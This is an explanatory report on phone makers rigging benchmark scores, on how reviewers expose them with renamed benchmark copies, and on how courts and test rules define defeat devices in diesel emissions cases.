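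The phone also set its CPU to a high speed as soon as one of these benchmarks opened, and kept it there even while the benchmark's menu was idle. Unlike the GPU's 532 MHz, which no game could reach, these CPU speeds were available to other apps if they had enough work, so the benchmarks gained only the time the CPU normally takes to speed up.

Klug and Shimpi found a Samsung system file that contained the label "BenchmarkBooster" and the names of four benchmark families, including AnTuTu and Quadrant. The phone gave GLBenchmark the same boost, but its name was missing from the file, and they could not explain why.

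Samsung replied the next day that the GPU's normal maximum was 533 MHz, and that the phone lowered this to 480 MHz for some games that might cause an overload over a long session. It said the browser, photo gallery, camera and video player could use the full speed, as could "certain benchmarking apps". Shimpi and Klug (2013) tested these claims in *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*. The browser, gallery and video player never went above 266 MHz. The camera reached 532 MHz, but never for more than a second. Only the benchmarks triggered a setting that seemed to raise the phone's heat limits and let it hold top speed.

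Shimpi and Klug accepted Samsung's reason for slowing games, since the last bit of speed uses a lot of power. But the same reason applies to graphics benchmarks, which people use to predict how well a phone will run games. If a phone got too hot running a game at 532 MHz, a benchmark score at 532 MHz could not predict the game's performance.

### The survey of October 2013

Two months later, Shimpi and Klug (2013) reported in *They're (Almost) All Dirty* that the CPU trick was common. Every maker AnandTech had worked with, except Apple and Motorola, was selling or had sold at least one device that ran its CPU at top speed when it recognised a benchmark. Of the 13 devices in their table, eight, from Samsung, HTC, LG and Asus, reacted to AnTuTu. The other five, which were two Motorola phones, two Nexus devices and Nvidia's Shield handheld games console, didn't react to any benchmark. The reviewers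 tested the devices they had to hand, so the proportion is weak evidence about the whole market.

The makers had to keep their lists up to date as new benchmarks appeared. Samsung's Galaxy S4 didn't react to 3DMark or Geekbench 3, but its Galaxy Note 3, which reached reviewers after AnandTech had exposed the S4, reacted to both.

Singling out benchmark apps raised scores only slightly. On the Note 3, the benchmark AndEBench scored 4.4 per cent higher than a version the phone didn't recognise, and part of that gap came from how the two versions were built. Shimpi and Klug put the overall effect at 0 to 5 per cent in their CPU tests and under 10 per cent in their graphics tests. They thought the makers were risking bad press for very little benefit.

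### A list from the chip supplier

Andrei Frumusanu, the forum member who had found the S4's behaviour, later wrote for AnandTech. His *Mobile Benchmark Cheating* (2020) describes tests of two Oppo phones with MediaTek chips. The phone with the older and weaker chip did better in PCMark, a benchmark that imitates everyday tasks. PCMark's publisher, UL, gave him a disguised copy of the benchmark, and the weaker phone's scores on the two versions differed by 30 per cent overall and by up to 75 per cent in some parts, such as writing.

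The explanation was in a file of power settings in the phone's firmware, which listed popular benchmarks by name and set them to run in "Sports Mode". This mode kept the phone's memory at its maximum speed and made the software quicker to raise the CPU's speed and slower to lower it. The list included newer benchmarks for AI tasks and even a corporate version of GFXBench used only by a small group that included reviewers.

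Frumusanu found nearly identical files in firmware from Vivo, Xiaomi, Realme, iVoomi and Sony phones, the oldest from 2016. He did not own all these phones, so for most of them he could show that the list was present but not how much it raised the scores. A version of the same Oppo phone with a Qualcomm chip instead of a MediaTek one treated benchmarks like any other app. He concluded that MediaTek included the list in the basic software it supplies with its chips. MediaTek supplied the list already filled in and switched on, unlike Bosch's function for Volkswagen.

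Oppo seems not to have fully understood the list. It deleted the entries in an update, but Frumusanu's phone kept boosting benchmarks. Oppo then explained that the old settings stayed in the phone's cache until the owner did a factory reset.

MediaTek answered that brands could configure their phones as they saw fit, that many companies ran their phones at full performance during benchmarks, and that this gave consumers an accurate picture of what the chip could do. Frumusanu thought this was partly fair for benchmarks that measure only the chip, as long as other apps can reach the same speeds. He had no clear evidence that Sports Mode unlocked speeds that other apps could not reach. But the argument fails for PCMark. A person writing a message would not get Sports Mode, so the writing score did not reflect the performance they would see. Frumusanu also could not tell whether MediaTek had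 developed the list on its own or a phone maker had asked for it.

### Slowing popular apps instead

The OnePlus 9 Pro, released in 2021, gave benchmarks an advantage without using a list of them. Frumusanu (2021), in *Examining OnePlus' Performance Behaviour*, noticed that the phone did well in most benchmarks but was strangely slow at browsing the web. Its software kept popular apps off the chip's fastest core or limited how fast that core could run. Benchmarks ran at full speed, as did any app the software didn't recognise.

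Frumusanu confirmed this by giving standard tests the identifiers of popular apps, and the developer of Geekbench did the same with his own benchmark.

| Test | Identifier used | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC (standard computing tasks) | Chrome | 20% |
| SPEC | Twitter | 36% |
| Geekbench 5 | Chrome or Twitter | about 20% |
| PCMark, writing | LinkedIn | 34% |
| PCMark, data manipulation | LinkedIn | 36% |

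He never found the list, so he tried apps one at a time. The phone slowed Google's apps, Microsoft Office, the main social networks, most browsers and nearly all of OnePlus's own apps. It slowed Uber but not its smaller rival Lyft. As in Volkswagen's first software, test behaviour was the default. The OnePlus ran every app at the speed reviewers would measure unless it recognised the app as a commonly used one.

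OnePlus said that buyers had complained about battery life and heat after the March launch, and that its engineers had spent the following months matching popular apps with the power they needed. That timeline is doubtful, because other sites' reviews published before the phone went on sale already showed the slowdown. The stated aim of saving power and reducing heat is more believable. AnandTech's battery test uses web browsing, and even with the browser slowed, the phone lasted 11.75 hours, against 13.98 for Samsung's Galaxy S21 Ultra. Few owners seem to have minded the slowdown, since the phone still felt responsive.

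But a reviewer would have measured speed with a benchmark that the phone did not slow down, and battery life with a browser that it did. The phone probably could not have achieved both results at once. Frumusanu expected the battery to drain faster if the browser ran at full speed, but he had not yet tested this.

Samsung's Game Optimizing Service (GOS) became a scandal the following March. Korean users posted a list of 10,000 apps from the service, and Android Authority's *Samsung might be throttling the performance of 10,000 apps* (2022) noted that the list included Instagram, Netflix and Samsung's own payment app but none of the main benchmarks. A Korean YouTuber changed the identifier of 3DMark, a benchmark, to that of the game Genshin Impact, and the benchmark's score fell drastically.

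Samsung said the list only helped the phone tell games from other apps and didn't slow the other apps. This is plausible, because such a list would have to contain both. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission, which fined Samsung over the service in October 2026, also found a much narrower practice. Korea JoongAng Daily's *FTC hits Samsung with 20.1 billion won fine* reports that the Galaxy S21 series capped 82 games and the S22 series capped 47.

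But the caps were severe and applied from the moment a game started, whatever the phone's temperature. When an S22 opened the game PUBG: New State, its top CPU speed fell from 2.99 to 0.94 GHz. Its top GPU speed fell from 818 to 220 MHz, according to OhmyNews' *공정위, 4년만 '갤럭시' 과징금 201억... 삼성 "법적 대응" 반발*. Samsung had advertised the phones as "the ultimate mobile gaming experience". It lifted the caps in a March 2022 update.

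Samsung denies deceiving anyone and plans to challenge the fine in court. According to 권 (2026), *삼성 "GOS는 성능 저하 아닌 최적화"…과징금 불복 예고*, the company argues that a steady picture over a long session matters more to a player than a top clock speed that lasts a few minutes. Samsung gave the commission results from its own experiments, in which the same phone ran the same game with and without the caps. With the caps, the phone stayed cooler and averaged more frames per second, because without them it slowed down more as it heated up. Samsung also complains that the commission ran no comparison of its own.

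The physics supports Samsung's argument, although the only test results come from the company. But it is a reason for the caps, not for exempting benchmarks from them. A graphics benchmark is meant to predict how games will run, so if caps make games run better, the benchmark should run under them too. The same reasoning counts against Samsung's 2013 defence of the Galaxy S4.

### What the makers gained and risked

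Benchmark scores were useful in advertising. According to The Korea Times' *FTC to slap $15.1 mil. fine on Samsung Electronics* (2026), the commission found that gaming performance was among the most effective ways to show off an expensive phone, and that many makers emphasised it. Brands also found it hard to make their phones noticeably faster than their rivals'. The Galaxy Note 3, the LG G2 and an Asus phone in the 2013 survey all used Qualcomm's Snapdragon 800 chip. Shimpi and Klug suggest that a score a few per cent higher could then give a marketing department the advantage it wanted.

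A list of benchmark apps costs little to write and maintain. Making a phone faster for every app would require a better chip, better cooling or a bigger battery, which would raise the cost of every phone.

The penalties were also small. In 2013 it was unclear what 3DMark's publisher could do to a maker that broke its rule against singling out the benchmark. GFXBench's publisher depended on licence fees from the phone makers it was supposed to police. A class action over the Galaxy S4 eventually cost Samsung $13.4 million.

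The Korean fine of 20.1 billion won ($15.2 million) was for misleading advertising rather than a benchmark score. It came to 0.5 per cent of about 4 trillion won in related sales. At that rate, hiding the caps would be profitable whenever it raised a maker's profit by more than 0.5 per cent of sales, even if the maker was certain to be caught. The commission's examiner had proposed up to 64.4 billion won, but the commission took into account that Samsung had fixed the problem. *FTC's Samsung penalty revives questions over regulatory consistency* (Lee, 2026) reports that the review took four years because the regulator had to verify technical issues.

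### Two firms with the same chip

A simple game with invented numbers shows why a maker might cheat even if it would prefer that nobody did. Two firms sell phones with the same chip, and each earns a profit of 100 if neither cheats. Writing and updating the list of benchmark apps costs a firm 1. If only one firm cheats, its phone ranks first and the firm takes 10 in profit from the other.

| | Firm B is honest | Firm B cheats |
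|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is honest** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 90, B earns 109 |
| **Firm A cheats** | A earns 109, B earns 90 | A earns 99, B earns 99 |

If B is honest, A earns 109 by cheating and 100 by staying honest. If B cheats, A earns 99 by cheating and 90 by staying honest. A therefore earns 9 more by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both cheat, their phones tie just as they would if both were honest, but each firm earns 1 less.

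Huawei gave almost the same reason when reviewers caught its phones cheating a couple of generations before the MediaTek case. According to Frumusanu, the company felt it had to cheat because others did, and it didn't want to lose to them on numbers that mattered in marketing. This may well have been its real motive, but the scores could still mislead buyers about how fast their phones ran. Shimpi and Klug had also thought it almost impossible to get any one maker to stop first.

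A penalty changes the outcome only if the firm expects it to cost more than 9. If reviewers expose half of all cheats, each exposure has to cost a firm more than 18 in fines and lost sales. Frumusanu says that makers dropped the practice in the years after 2013 because they feared the press, which suggests that bad publicity was sometimes costly enough. Apple had less to gain from cheating, probably because no other brand sold phones with its chips and software.

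Slowing popular apps can benefit a phone maker more than boosting benchmarks. Boosting only raises the score, and it drains the battery faster, which counts against the phone in a test like PCMark that also measures battery life. If the maker slows everyday apps instead, the phone keeps its full benchmark score and its battery lasts longer, which customers notice.

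## How did reviewers catch the phones, and why does it recur?

Reviewers caught the phones by running the same benchmark twice, once under its own name and once under a name the phone's software was not set to detect. Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 scored higher under the benchmark's own name in 2013, as did Huawei phones in 2018 and phones from two other Chinese makers, Nubia and Vivo, in 2026. Exposure often stopped a company from cheating, at least for a while, but it did little to deter other companies, because the penalties were small and applied only to phones that reviewers had already caught.

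### The renamed-app test

In a renamed-app test, the tester runs two copies of a benchmark on the same phone, the public copy and one with a different app identifier, and compares the scores. Both copies do the same work, so if the public copy consistently scores higher, the phone must be reacting to the identifier.

Running the same benchmark under a different name is a cleaner experiment than the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, because only the name changes and the phone maker can't attribute a different result to the test conditions. The road tests compared a car's emissions on the road with its emissions on rollers, so Volkswagen could blame driving conditions for the difference.

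The tester still has to let the phone cool between runs, because a phone that is warm from the first run may slow down in the second. Repeating the runs in the opposite order also helps. The two copies should come from the same code, built in the same way.

The disguised copy usually comes from the benchmark's publisher. Publishers give these copies to reviewers but do not release them, because phone makers could easily spot a released copy, as Frumusanu explains in *The Raw Benchmark Numbers*. Reviewers usually report how far the public score exceeds the disguised one. A public score 25 per cent higher corresponds to a gap of 0.8, which is the disguised score divided by the public one.

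### Samsung and Sony, 2013 to 2014

Reviewers caught the Galaxy S4 partly by luck, because Samsung had left the GPU speed readable and raised it for only one of two benchmarks that ran the same basic tests. Klug and Shimpi hoped that Samsung would not respond to the embarrassment by hiding the GPU speed.

Two months later, the technology site Ars Technica noticed that the Galaxy Note 3 performed much better than the LG G2, which had an identical 2.3 GHz chip, according to International Business Times' *Samsung Galaxy Note 3 Specs*. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Accused of Manipulating Benchmarks Again* reports that the Note 3 switched off three of its four CPU cores when idle and slowed the fourth to 300 MHz, but kept all four at 2.3 GHz when a benchmark was open. Ars Technica then took the benchmark Geekbench 3 apart, renamed it "Stealthbench 3" and put it back together.

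Geekbench's *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (2014) reports that the boost raised Geekbench 3 scores by up to 20 per cent. International Business Times reports 50 per cent in one case.

AnandTech tested renamed benchmarks on the same phone and found smaller differences. In the graphics benchmark Basemark X, the public copy was 3.3 per cent faster than the renamed one on-screen and 10 per cent faster off-screen. The phone did not boost GFXBench, and a renamed copy scored about the same as the public one, so renaming alone did not lower scores. Shimpi and Klug expected the time saved by boosting to add up in benchmarks made of many short tasks, which may be why some benchmarks gained much more than others.

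AnandTech began renaming all its benchmarks as a precaution. Geekbench's developer instead added a "boost detector" to the app, which attached a report to every result that users uploaded. The developer used thousands of these reports to identify five Samsung and five Sony devices that boosted Geekbench scores. The boost had appeared in Android 4.3, so the developer removed those devices' Android 4.3 results from the Geekbench chart. It also found that Samsung had dropped the boost in its Android 4.4 update.

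### Huawei and Honor in 2018

Most makers had stopped by then, although in 2017 XDA Developers, a site for Android enthusiasts, had caught the Chinese maker OnePlus boosting its scores on Geekbench and other benchmarks. OnePlus ended the practice with its next phone, the 5T, according to the site's *Huawei P20, Huawei Nova 3, and Honor Play delisted from 3DMark*.

Frumusanu and Cutress (2018) describe in *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour* how they found the next case by accident while testing another feature. The Honor Play, from a Huawei sub-brand, did worse than Huawei's P20 phones, which had the same chip. The two reviewers compared public benchmarks with disguised copies from the publishers. In one GFXBench test, the Honor Play drew 127.36 frames a second at 8.57 watts when it recognised the app, and 66.54 frames a second at 4.39 watts when it did not.

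Huawei's phones let benchmarks run at the chip's advertised speed, but no faster, while strict heat limits slowed every other app. Disguised copies of the benchmarks could briefly draw as much power as the public versions, but the phone then cut their power sharply, in some cases to 2.2 watts.

The boost also hid a difference between the phones. The P20, P20 Pro and Honor Play scored almost the same on the public benchmarks. The P20 Pro, the most expensive of the three, did better on the disguised benchmarks because it was the largest and cooled better. A buyer who trusted the public scores would have seen no gaming advantage in paying more for it.

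AnandTech itself had published some inflated scores because its earlier reviews had not used a disguised copy of 3DMark. Frumusanu retested the phones and corrected the figures. He found the behaviour only in phones with Huawei's 2018 software, not in older models such as the Mate 9 and P10.

UL (2018) confirmed the finding two days after AnandTech published it. Scores from the public 3DMark app were up to 47 per cent higher than those from UL's private copy. UL delisted the P20 Pro, Nova 3 and Honor Play on its own evidence and the P20 on AnandTech's. John Poole, the developer of Geekbench, also ran a private build of Geekbench on a P20 Pro and found the same behaviour, according to PC Perspective's *Huawei Kirin Cheating Extends to Geekbench* (2018).

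The delisting was temporary. A day later, UL (2018) and Huawei issued a joint statement in which Huawei attributed the behaviour to an "artificial intelligent" system that allocates the phone's resources. Huawei promised to let all users turn on the faster mode themselves, and UL promised to restore the scores once Huawei had done so. Huawei also told Frumusanu and Cutress that third parties would verify the benchmark figures in its future presentations.

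### The RedMagic 11 Pro

Android Authority's *That's not cool* (2026) describes a March 2026 video by Saityo, a Japanese-language YouTuber, who tested the RedMagic 11 Pro, a gaming phone made by Nubia. The phone reached about 55 °C when it ran the standard version of 3DMark and could not finish the benchmark's stress test. With a disguised version, it finished the test and peaked at about 40 °C. The phone overheated on the standard version despite having a fan and liquid cooling, which most phones lack.

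UL obtained the phones and ran its own test, described in UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026). The public app scored up to 24 per cent higher than a private, renamed copy, and parts of the phones' surface exceeded 50 °C. The phones seemed to be running the public app in something like "Diablo mode", an optional setting that uses more power and that Nubia had warned owners not to use for long periods. UL could not find a way to switch the behaviour off in 3DMark. In April it delisted the RedMagic 11 Pro and 11 Pro+ and advised owners not to run the stress tests on them.

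Nubia denied doing anything unethical. In a statement quoted in Android Authority's *Nubia defends the ethics of REDMAGIC 11 Pro benchmark manipulation*, it said its scores show what the hardware can do and players can get the same performance in any demanding app by turning on Diablo mode. It also pointed to the phone's cooling system, which it designed to handle the heat.

This defence has some merit. The phone did run that fast, and an owner who plays in Diablo mode may get more speed than UL's private copy measured. But the owner has to choose that mode, while the phone turned it on automatically for 3DMark. UL allows optional modes as long as they are off by default, so Nubia could have left Diablo mode off and invited reviewers to publish a second score with it on. The defence also does not explain the stress test. If the phone overheats before the test ends, its peak score is a poor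 guide to a long gaming session in any mode.

### The Vivo X Fold6

A more recent case involves the X Fold6, a folding phone that Vivo planned to unveil on 26 June 2026 (Notebookcheck, 2026). *Too hot to review* reports that when Notebookcheck tested the phone, it got so hot that 3DMark's stress tests aborted. The site asked UL, which supplied a disguised copy of the app because it suspected that the phone was recognising the original.

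The tests finished with that copy, but the scores fell. Androidphoria's *Acusan a Vivo de hacer trampa en las pruebas de rendimiento* reports 2,962 points for the public app and 1,981 for the copy in one 3DMark test, and 1,363 and 883 in another. Notebookcheck lowered the phone's rating. As of 16 October 2026, UL's recent news included no notice about Vivo, though UL could have delisted the phone without announcing it.

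In 2020 Frumusanu found MediaTek's list of benchmarks in Vivo firmware, although Androidphoria treats Vivo as new to such accusations. The X Fold6 has a MediaTek chip too, and the renamed-app test cannot show whether Vivo or MediaTek was responsible this time.

| Phone | Year | Benchmark | Public score above disguised score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Note 3 | 2013 | Basemark X | 3% and 10% | 0.97 and 0.91 |
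| Galaxy Note 3 | 2013 | Geekbench 3 | up to 20% | 0.83 |
| Honor Play | 2018 | GFXBench T-Rex | 91% | 0.52 |
| Huawei and Honor models | 2018 | 3DMark | up to 47% | 0.68 |
| RedMagic 11 Pro and Pro+ | 2026 | 3DMark | up to 24% | 0.81 |
| Vivo X Fold6 | 2026 | 3DMark, two tests | 50% and 54% | 0.67 and 0.65 |

The later boosts in the table are mostly larger, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ. In 2013 the Note 3 only reached its normal top speed sooner. The Huawei phones exempted benchmarks from the heat limits that applied to everything else. Frumusanu thought 3.5 to 4.4 watts was a sensible limit for a phone running 3D graphics, and the Honor Play's chip could use about twice as much. Makers gain more by lifting the limits for a benchmark as chips become able to draw more power than a phone can shed as heat.

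### What the makers paid

Delisting removes a phone from a benchmark's ranking. The publisher of 3DMark delisted several phones after the 2013 cases, Geekbench removed ten devices from its chart in 2014, and UL delisted four Huawei and Honor models in 2018 and two RedMagic models in 2026. None of these actions involved a fine, and the makers could keep selling the phones. Nobody seems to have measured the lost sales.

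Buyers in California sued Samsung over the Galaxy S4. To settle, Samsung agreed to pay $2.8 million in cash and accept an injunction that the buyers' lawyers valued at $10.6 million. For three years, the injunction required Samsung's American business to get confirmation from its supplier that new phones did not contain software to detect and boost benchmarks. Press reports, such as Android Authority's *Samsung will pay Galaxy S4 owners $10 for benchmark cheating* (2019), put the settlement at $13.4 million, which is the cash plus the lawyers' valuation of the injunction.

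In *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications America* (2021), the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement but rejected the $13.4 million valuation. About 367,000 people qualified, and 7,468 claimed up to $10 each. The lawyers had justified the $10 cap by arguing that the processor cost about $20 and the boost was worth no more than half that.

| Where the $2.8 million went | Amount |
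|---|---|
| Buyers who claimed | at most $74,680 |
| Their lawyers' fees | $840,000 |
| Lawyers' expenses and administration | up to about $257,000 |
| Daniel Norcia, who brought the case | $3,000 |
| A technology law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley | the remainder, about $1.6 million |

Samsung therefore paid about $7.60 for each qualifying buyer, seven years after the lawsuit began. An expert hired by the buyers' lawyers estimated that Samsung gained $10.6 million from the boost, nearly four times what it paid. The judge doubted his data and methods, so the estimate is weak evidence that cheating was profitable. But the settlement was too small to deter a company of Samsung's size.

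### Why it keeps coming back

Being caught led Samsung and OnePlus to remove their benchmark boosts. But both later sold phones that slowed popular apps and not benchmarks, so they had stopped one method without giving up the advantage.

Each round of exposure also left other companies unaffected. Reviewers caught Samsung, Sony, HTC, LG and Asus in 2013 and 2014, OnePlus in 2017 and Huawei in 2018. Android Authority mentions a case involving Realme's GT7 Pro more than a year before the RedMagic one. A new brand has less reputation to lose than an established one, and a high score may be the easiest way to get noticed. Benchmark scores matter less in advertising ordinary phones than they once did, but Android Authority points out that they still attract attention for gaming phones, where speed is the main selling point.

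Android Authority also asks why a maker would boost a phone's scores if the benchmark's publisher will then delist the phone. One answer is that reviewers score a phone when it is new, and the publisher delists it only after someone has become suspicious, obtained a disguised copy of the benchmark and repeated the test. By then, buyers have seen the scores. AnandTech published its P20 review months before it realised that the 3DMark figures were wrong.

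Cheating also recurs because UL penalises the phone already on sale but cannot keep the maker's next one off the market, whereas California's regulator threatened to do that with Volkswagen's cars. In 2013, Shimpi and Klug thought that chip suppliers and Google, which develops Android, could put pressure on phone makers, but they knew of no chip supplier that had publicly criticised one.

Reviewers also tend to catch the clumsy cases. They investigated the RedMagic and Vivo phones after a phone overheated or aborted a test, and the Note 3 and the Honor Play stood out against phones with the same chip. A maker that raised its scores by 5 per cent and kept its phone cool might never give anyone a reason to ask for a disguised copy of the benchmark, so there are probably more cases than the known ones.

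### What the test misses

Running a renamed copy of a benchmark exposes only phones that recognise the benchmark by name. If a phone's software instead looked for the kind of work that benchmarks do, such as several minutes of heavy graphics with nobody touching the screen, it would speed up for both the original and the renamed copy, and the scores would match. Volkswagen's software worked more like this, because it recognised a pattern of driving.

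Shimpi and Klug predicted in 2013 that phone makers would move on to detecting a benchmark's code or behaviour. The cases that reviewers have proved since then mostly involve phones that detect a benchmark by its name. Makers may have stuck to names because keeping a list takes little effort and still works. But reviewers have mainly used a test that catches only detection by name, so they would have missed detection by code or behaviour.

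The choice of name matters as well. A benchmark with an unfamiliar name would have revealed nothing on the OnePlus 9 Pro, which slowed only the popular apps it recognised. A thorough test would therefore use three names:

| What the phone does | Benchmark's own name | Unknown name | Popular app's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosts listed benchmarks | fast | normal | normal |
| Slows listed apps | fast | fast | slow |
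| Reacts to the type of work | fast | fast | fast |
| Treats all apps alike | normal | normal | normal |

The last two phones would each score the same under all three names, and the tester could not tell whether that score was "fast" or "normal". To tell the phones apart, the tester has to change the work they do, for example by measuring real games and comparing the results with the benchmark. This was difficult on phones in 2018. Frumusanu and Cutress report that big game studios showed little interest in adding test modes to their games. Measuring a game's frame rate from outside could require full control of the phone's software, which Huawei had recently stopped its customers from obtaining.

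## Where does tuning end and cheating begin?

The line between tuning and cheating depends on which rule applies. Under American rules, and under European law as the EU Court of Justice reads it, a carmaker breaks the law if its software weakens emissions controls in normal driving without an accepted reason. In July 2026 the High Court in London held that the software must also have the purpose of doing better in the test. UL's rules for phone benchmarks apply regardless of purpose.

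Volkswagen's software, which compared each trip with stored test cycles, was illegal under all these readings of the law. The readings lead to different answers for products that perform worse outside the test for reasons that may be technical, commercial or both.

### The wording of the rules

Under the American rule, a device is prohibited if it weakens the emissions controls in normal driving and no exception applies. The regulator doesn't have to show why the maker added it.

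Article 3(10) of EU Regulation 715/2007 defines a defeat device in nearly the same words as the American rule. Article 5(2) bans defeat devices, with three exceptions. A maker may use a device that is needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to operate the vehicle safely, one that works only while the engine is starting, or one that works only in conditions that the official test substantially includes.

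Lawyers have disputed the meaning of "purpose" in Article 3(10), which defines a defeat device as something that senses a condition "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" part of the emissions controls. Read literally, the definition excludes very little, because any software that adjusts the controls has the purpose of adjusting them. Carmakers have argued that the law is aimed only at software meant to fool the test.

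Under UL Solutions' benchmark rules, a phone "may not detect the launch of the benchmark executable", and its maker may not use data about the benchmark's workload to speed it up. UL makes two exceptions. A device may recognise the app if that is how it generally switches on a feature, such as running several graphics chips together. It may also do so if the benchmark would otherwise fail to work, but UL must approve this in advance.

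UL Solutions permits a faster mode only if the owner has explicitly selected it, so Nubia's defence of its scores made no difference. UL begins its answer to makers who deny cheating with the words "Whatever their intentions".

| | United States | EU Regulation 715/2007 | UL's benchmark rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule bans | Devices that weaken controls in normal driving | The same, though courts disagree on whether the device must aim at the test | Detecting the benchmark or treating it differently from other apps |
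| Does the maker's purpose matter? | No | No for the EU Court, yes in England | No |
| Main exception | Protecting the vehicle from damage or accident | Protecting the engine, and safe operation | Optional modes that are off by default |

UL bans benchmark detection, but the OnePlus 9 Pro didn't need it, because it slowed popular apps and left everything else alone. UL could still object that the phone did not run the benchmark like other apps, but the phone ran some apps at full speed and others slowly, so "other apps" is ambiguous.

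### The grey cases

The Fiat 500X used a timer rather than stored test cycles. Contag's team found that its engine computer emptied the NOx trap less often once the engine had been running for 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes). The European test took 1,180 seconds, so it ended seven minutes before the change. On an hour's drive, the trap would be emptied at the full rate for only 44 per cent of the time.

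Fiat's timer worked the same way on the road as on the test rollers, so a driver who made only short trips would have had a clean car. The software did not recognise the test and did not have to, because no official European test lasted long enough for the timer to run out. Engine protection is a poor explanation for a plain timer, because the risk to an engine depends on heat and load, which a timer does not measure.

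Emissions controls that weaken in cool weather are harder to judge. Engineers call the temperature range in which the controls work fully a "thermal window". Cold exhaust can condense in the recirculation system and leave deposits, so engineers have a real reason to recirculate less of it on cold days. But a carmaker that sets the lower end of the window at 15 °C also saves fuel and avoids soot for much of the year in northern Europe, and the official test, run at 20 to 30 °C, never reveals the weaker controls.

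Road tests can show that a car pollutes too much without showing which of these explanations is right. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder's *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars* reports the West Virginia team's tests of diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups, both made by Fiat Chrysler. The 2015 Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the American NOx limit on urban and rural roads, and the Rams emitted up to about 25 times the limit on motorways.

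The team also converted its road routes into speed schedules and drove those on the rollers. This improved on the Volkswagen study, because if a car is clean on the rollers and dirty on the road at the same speeds, speed cannot explain the difference. However, the roller version left out the hills, and the team's motorway route was hilly, so the extra load may explain part of the excess emissions.

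Under American law, the EPA could object to a carmaker's failure to declare auxiliary devices without first proving that the company had meant to fool a test. In January 2017, the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of leaving at least eight such devices off its declarations.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. LSA Magazine (2016) reports that about 90 per cent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the limit. If high emissions on the road proved cheating, nearly the whole industry would have been cheating.

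Most of these makers did not hide what their software did, but claimed that it fell under an exception. John German of the ICCT, which had commissioned the Volkswagen study, told the magazine that some such claims are valid. For example, a car climbing a mountain may have to switch off its emissions controls temporarily to avoid burning out the catalyst. He called the justifications based on air temperature and restarting a warm engine "mostly bogus" from an engineering point of view. German is an experienced engineer in this field, but his employer campaigns for cleaner cars.

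### The EU Court's broad reading

The EU Court of Justice interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide the individual cases. Its rulings since 2020 have left carmakers very little room.

In *CLCV*, decided in December 2020, the EU Court of Justice considered software that opened the exhaust recirculation valve wider when it detected an approval test. The Court held that this was a defeat device even if the controls occasionally worked as well in normal driving. It also limited the exception for engine protection to immediate risks of damage that make the car dangerous to drive. A maker cannot rely on soot deposits or ageing, because they are ordinary results of using an engine.

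*GSMB Invest* and two related cases in July 2022 concerned a thermal window in the update that Volkswagen had installed to replace its original cheating software. With the update, exhaust recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The Court pointed out that people in Europe often drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes, and held that such a window is a defeat device. The ruling did not depend on the software recognising a test.

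The Court then ruled out most uses of the remaining defence. A maker has to show that the device protects the engine and keeps the car safe to drive, and that no other technical solution existed when the car gained approval. A maker cannot use the exception for a device that has to operate for most of the year, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

In a March 2023 ruling on a Mercedes, the Court added that EU law protects individual buyers, who must be able to claim compensation from the maker.

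### The High Court judgment of July 2026

About 1.6 million owners of Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels sued carmakers in London. The court tried a group of issues first, using 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The claimants alleged about 40 defeat devices, of which only about seven allegedly recognised the test cycle. Nobody alleged that any of the 40 was the same as Volkswagen's.

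The two sides in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* were far apart (Cockerill, 2026). The claimants wanted the emissions controls to work much as they did in the test at any temperature from −15 to 40 °C. Under their reading, a device that briefly cut exhaust recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10 °C would have been illegal. Cockerill, the judge, thought this would outlaw all or nearly all Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels. But some of the makers' arguments came close to giving them "carte blanche – so long as the test is passed".

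She chose a definition close to the makers' position. Under it, a defeat device must sense one or more parameters of the test, and it must objectively operate with the purpose of making the emissions controls work better when it senses a test than in other driving. Worse performance on the road is not enough. Both sides had agreed that the law did not require these cars to meet the emissions limits outside the test.

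"Objectively" means that a court can infer the purpose from the design, without an engineer's admission. But the judge also wrote that the purpose must be "intentional and/or impermissible", which leaves some doubt about how much a claimant must prove about the maker's state of mind. The High Court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), says simply that there must be an intention.

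The EU Court's rulings did not prevent the judge from using her definition. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* explains that English courts remain bound by what the EU Court decided before the end of 2020, but may depart from later rulings that do not follow from the earlier ones. The judge followed *CLCV*, decided two weeks before the cut-off, on what counts as damage to an engine. Its account of a device that detects the test in order to do better in it is compatible with her definition. She declined to follow the later *GSMB Invest* ruling, which she considered flawed in its legal reasoning and based on a factual error by the court that had referred the case.

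She also made the engine exception easier to use than the EU Court had. The maker has to show either engine protection or safe operation, not both. The exception can apply to a device that is active for most of the year, and the maker does not have to prove that no other solution existed.

### What the court found for each maker

Three of the 20 sample cars had illegal devices, according to Leigh Day (2026), one of the firms acting for the claimants. The judge also worked out the results under a broader definition, in case a higher court preferred one. For that purpose she took normal driving to mean temperatures of 3 to 30 °C, altitudes up to 600 metres and no more than 95 per cent of the engine's range.

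| Maker | Illegal devices | What a broader definition might add |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | A coolant device in one sample car | Controls that depend on air temperature, but with no proven loss of effectiveness |
| Ford | None | Temperature and altitude limits in some cars, again with no proven loss |
| Peugeot-Citroën | A fuel injection strategy in two Euro 5 sample cars | Urea dosing, but only if normal driving is as wide as the claimants argued |
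| Renault | None | Reduced controls at high engine load, among others, with a proven loss |
| Nissan | None | Reduced controls at high engine load and high temperature, with a proven loss |

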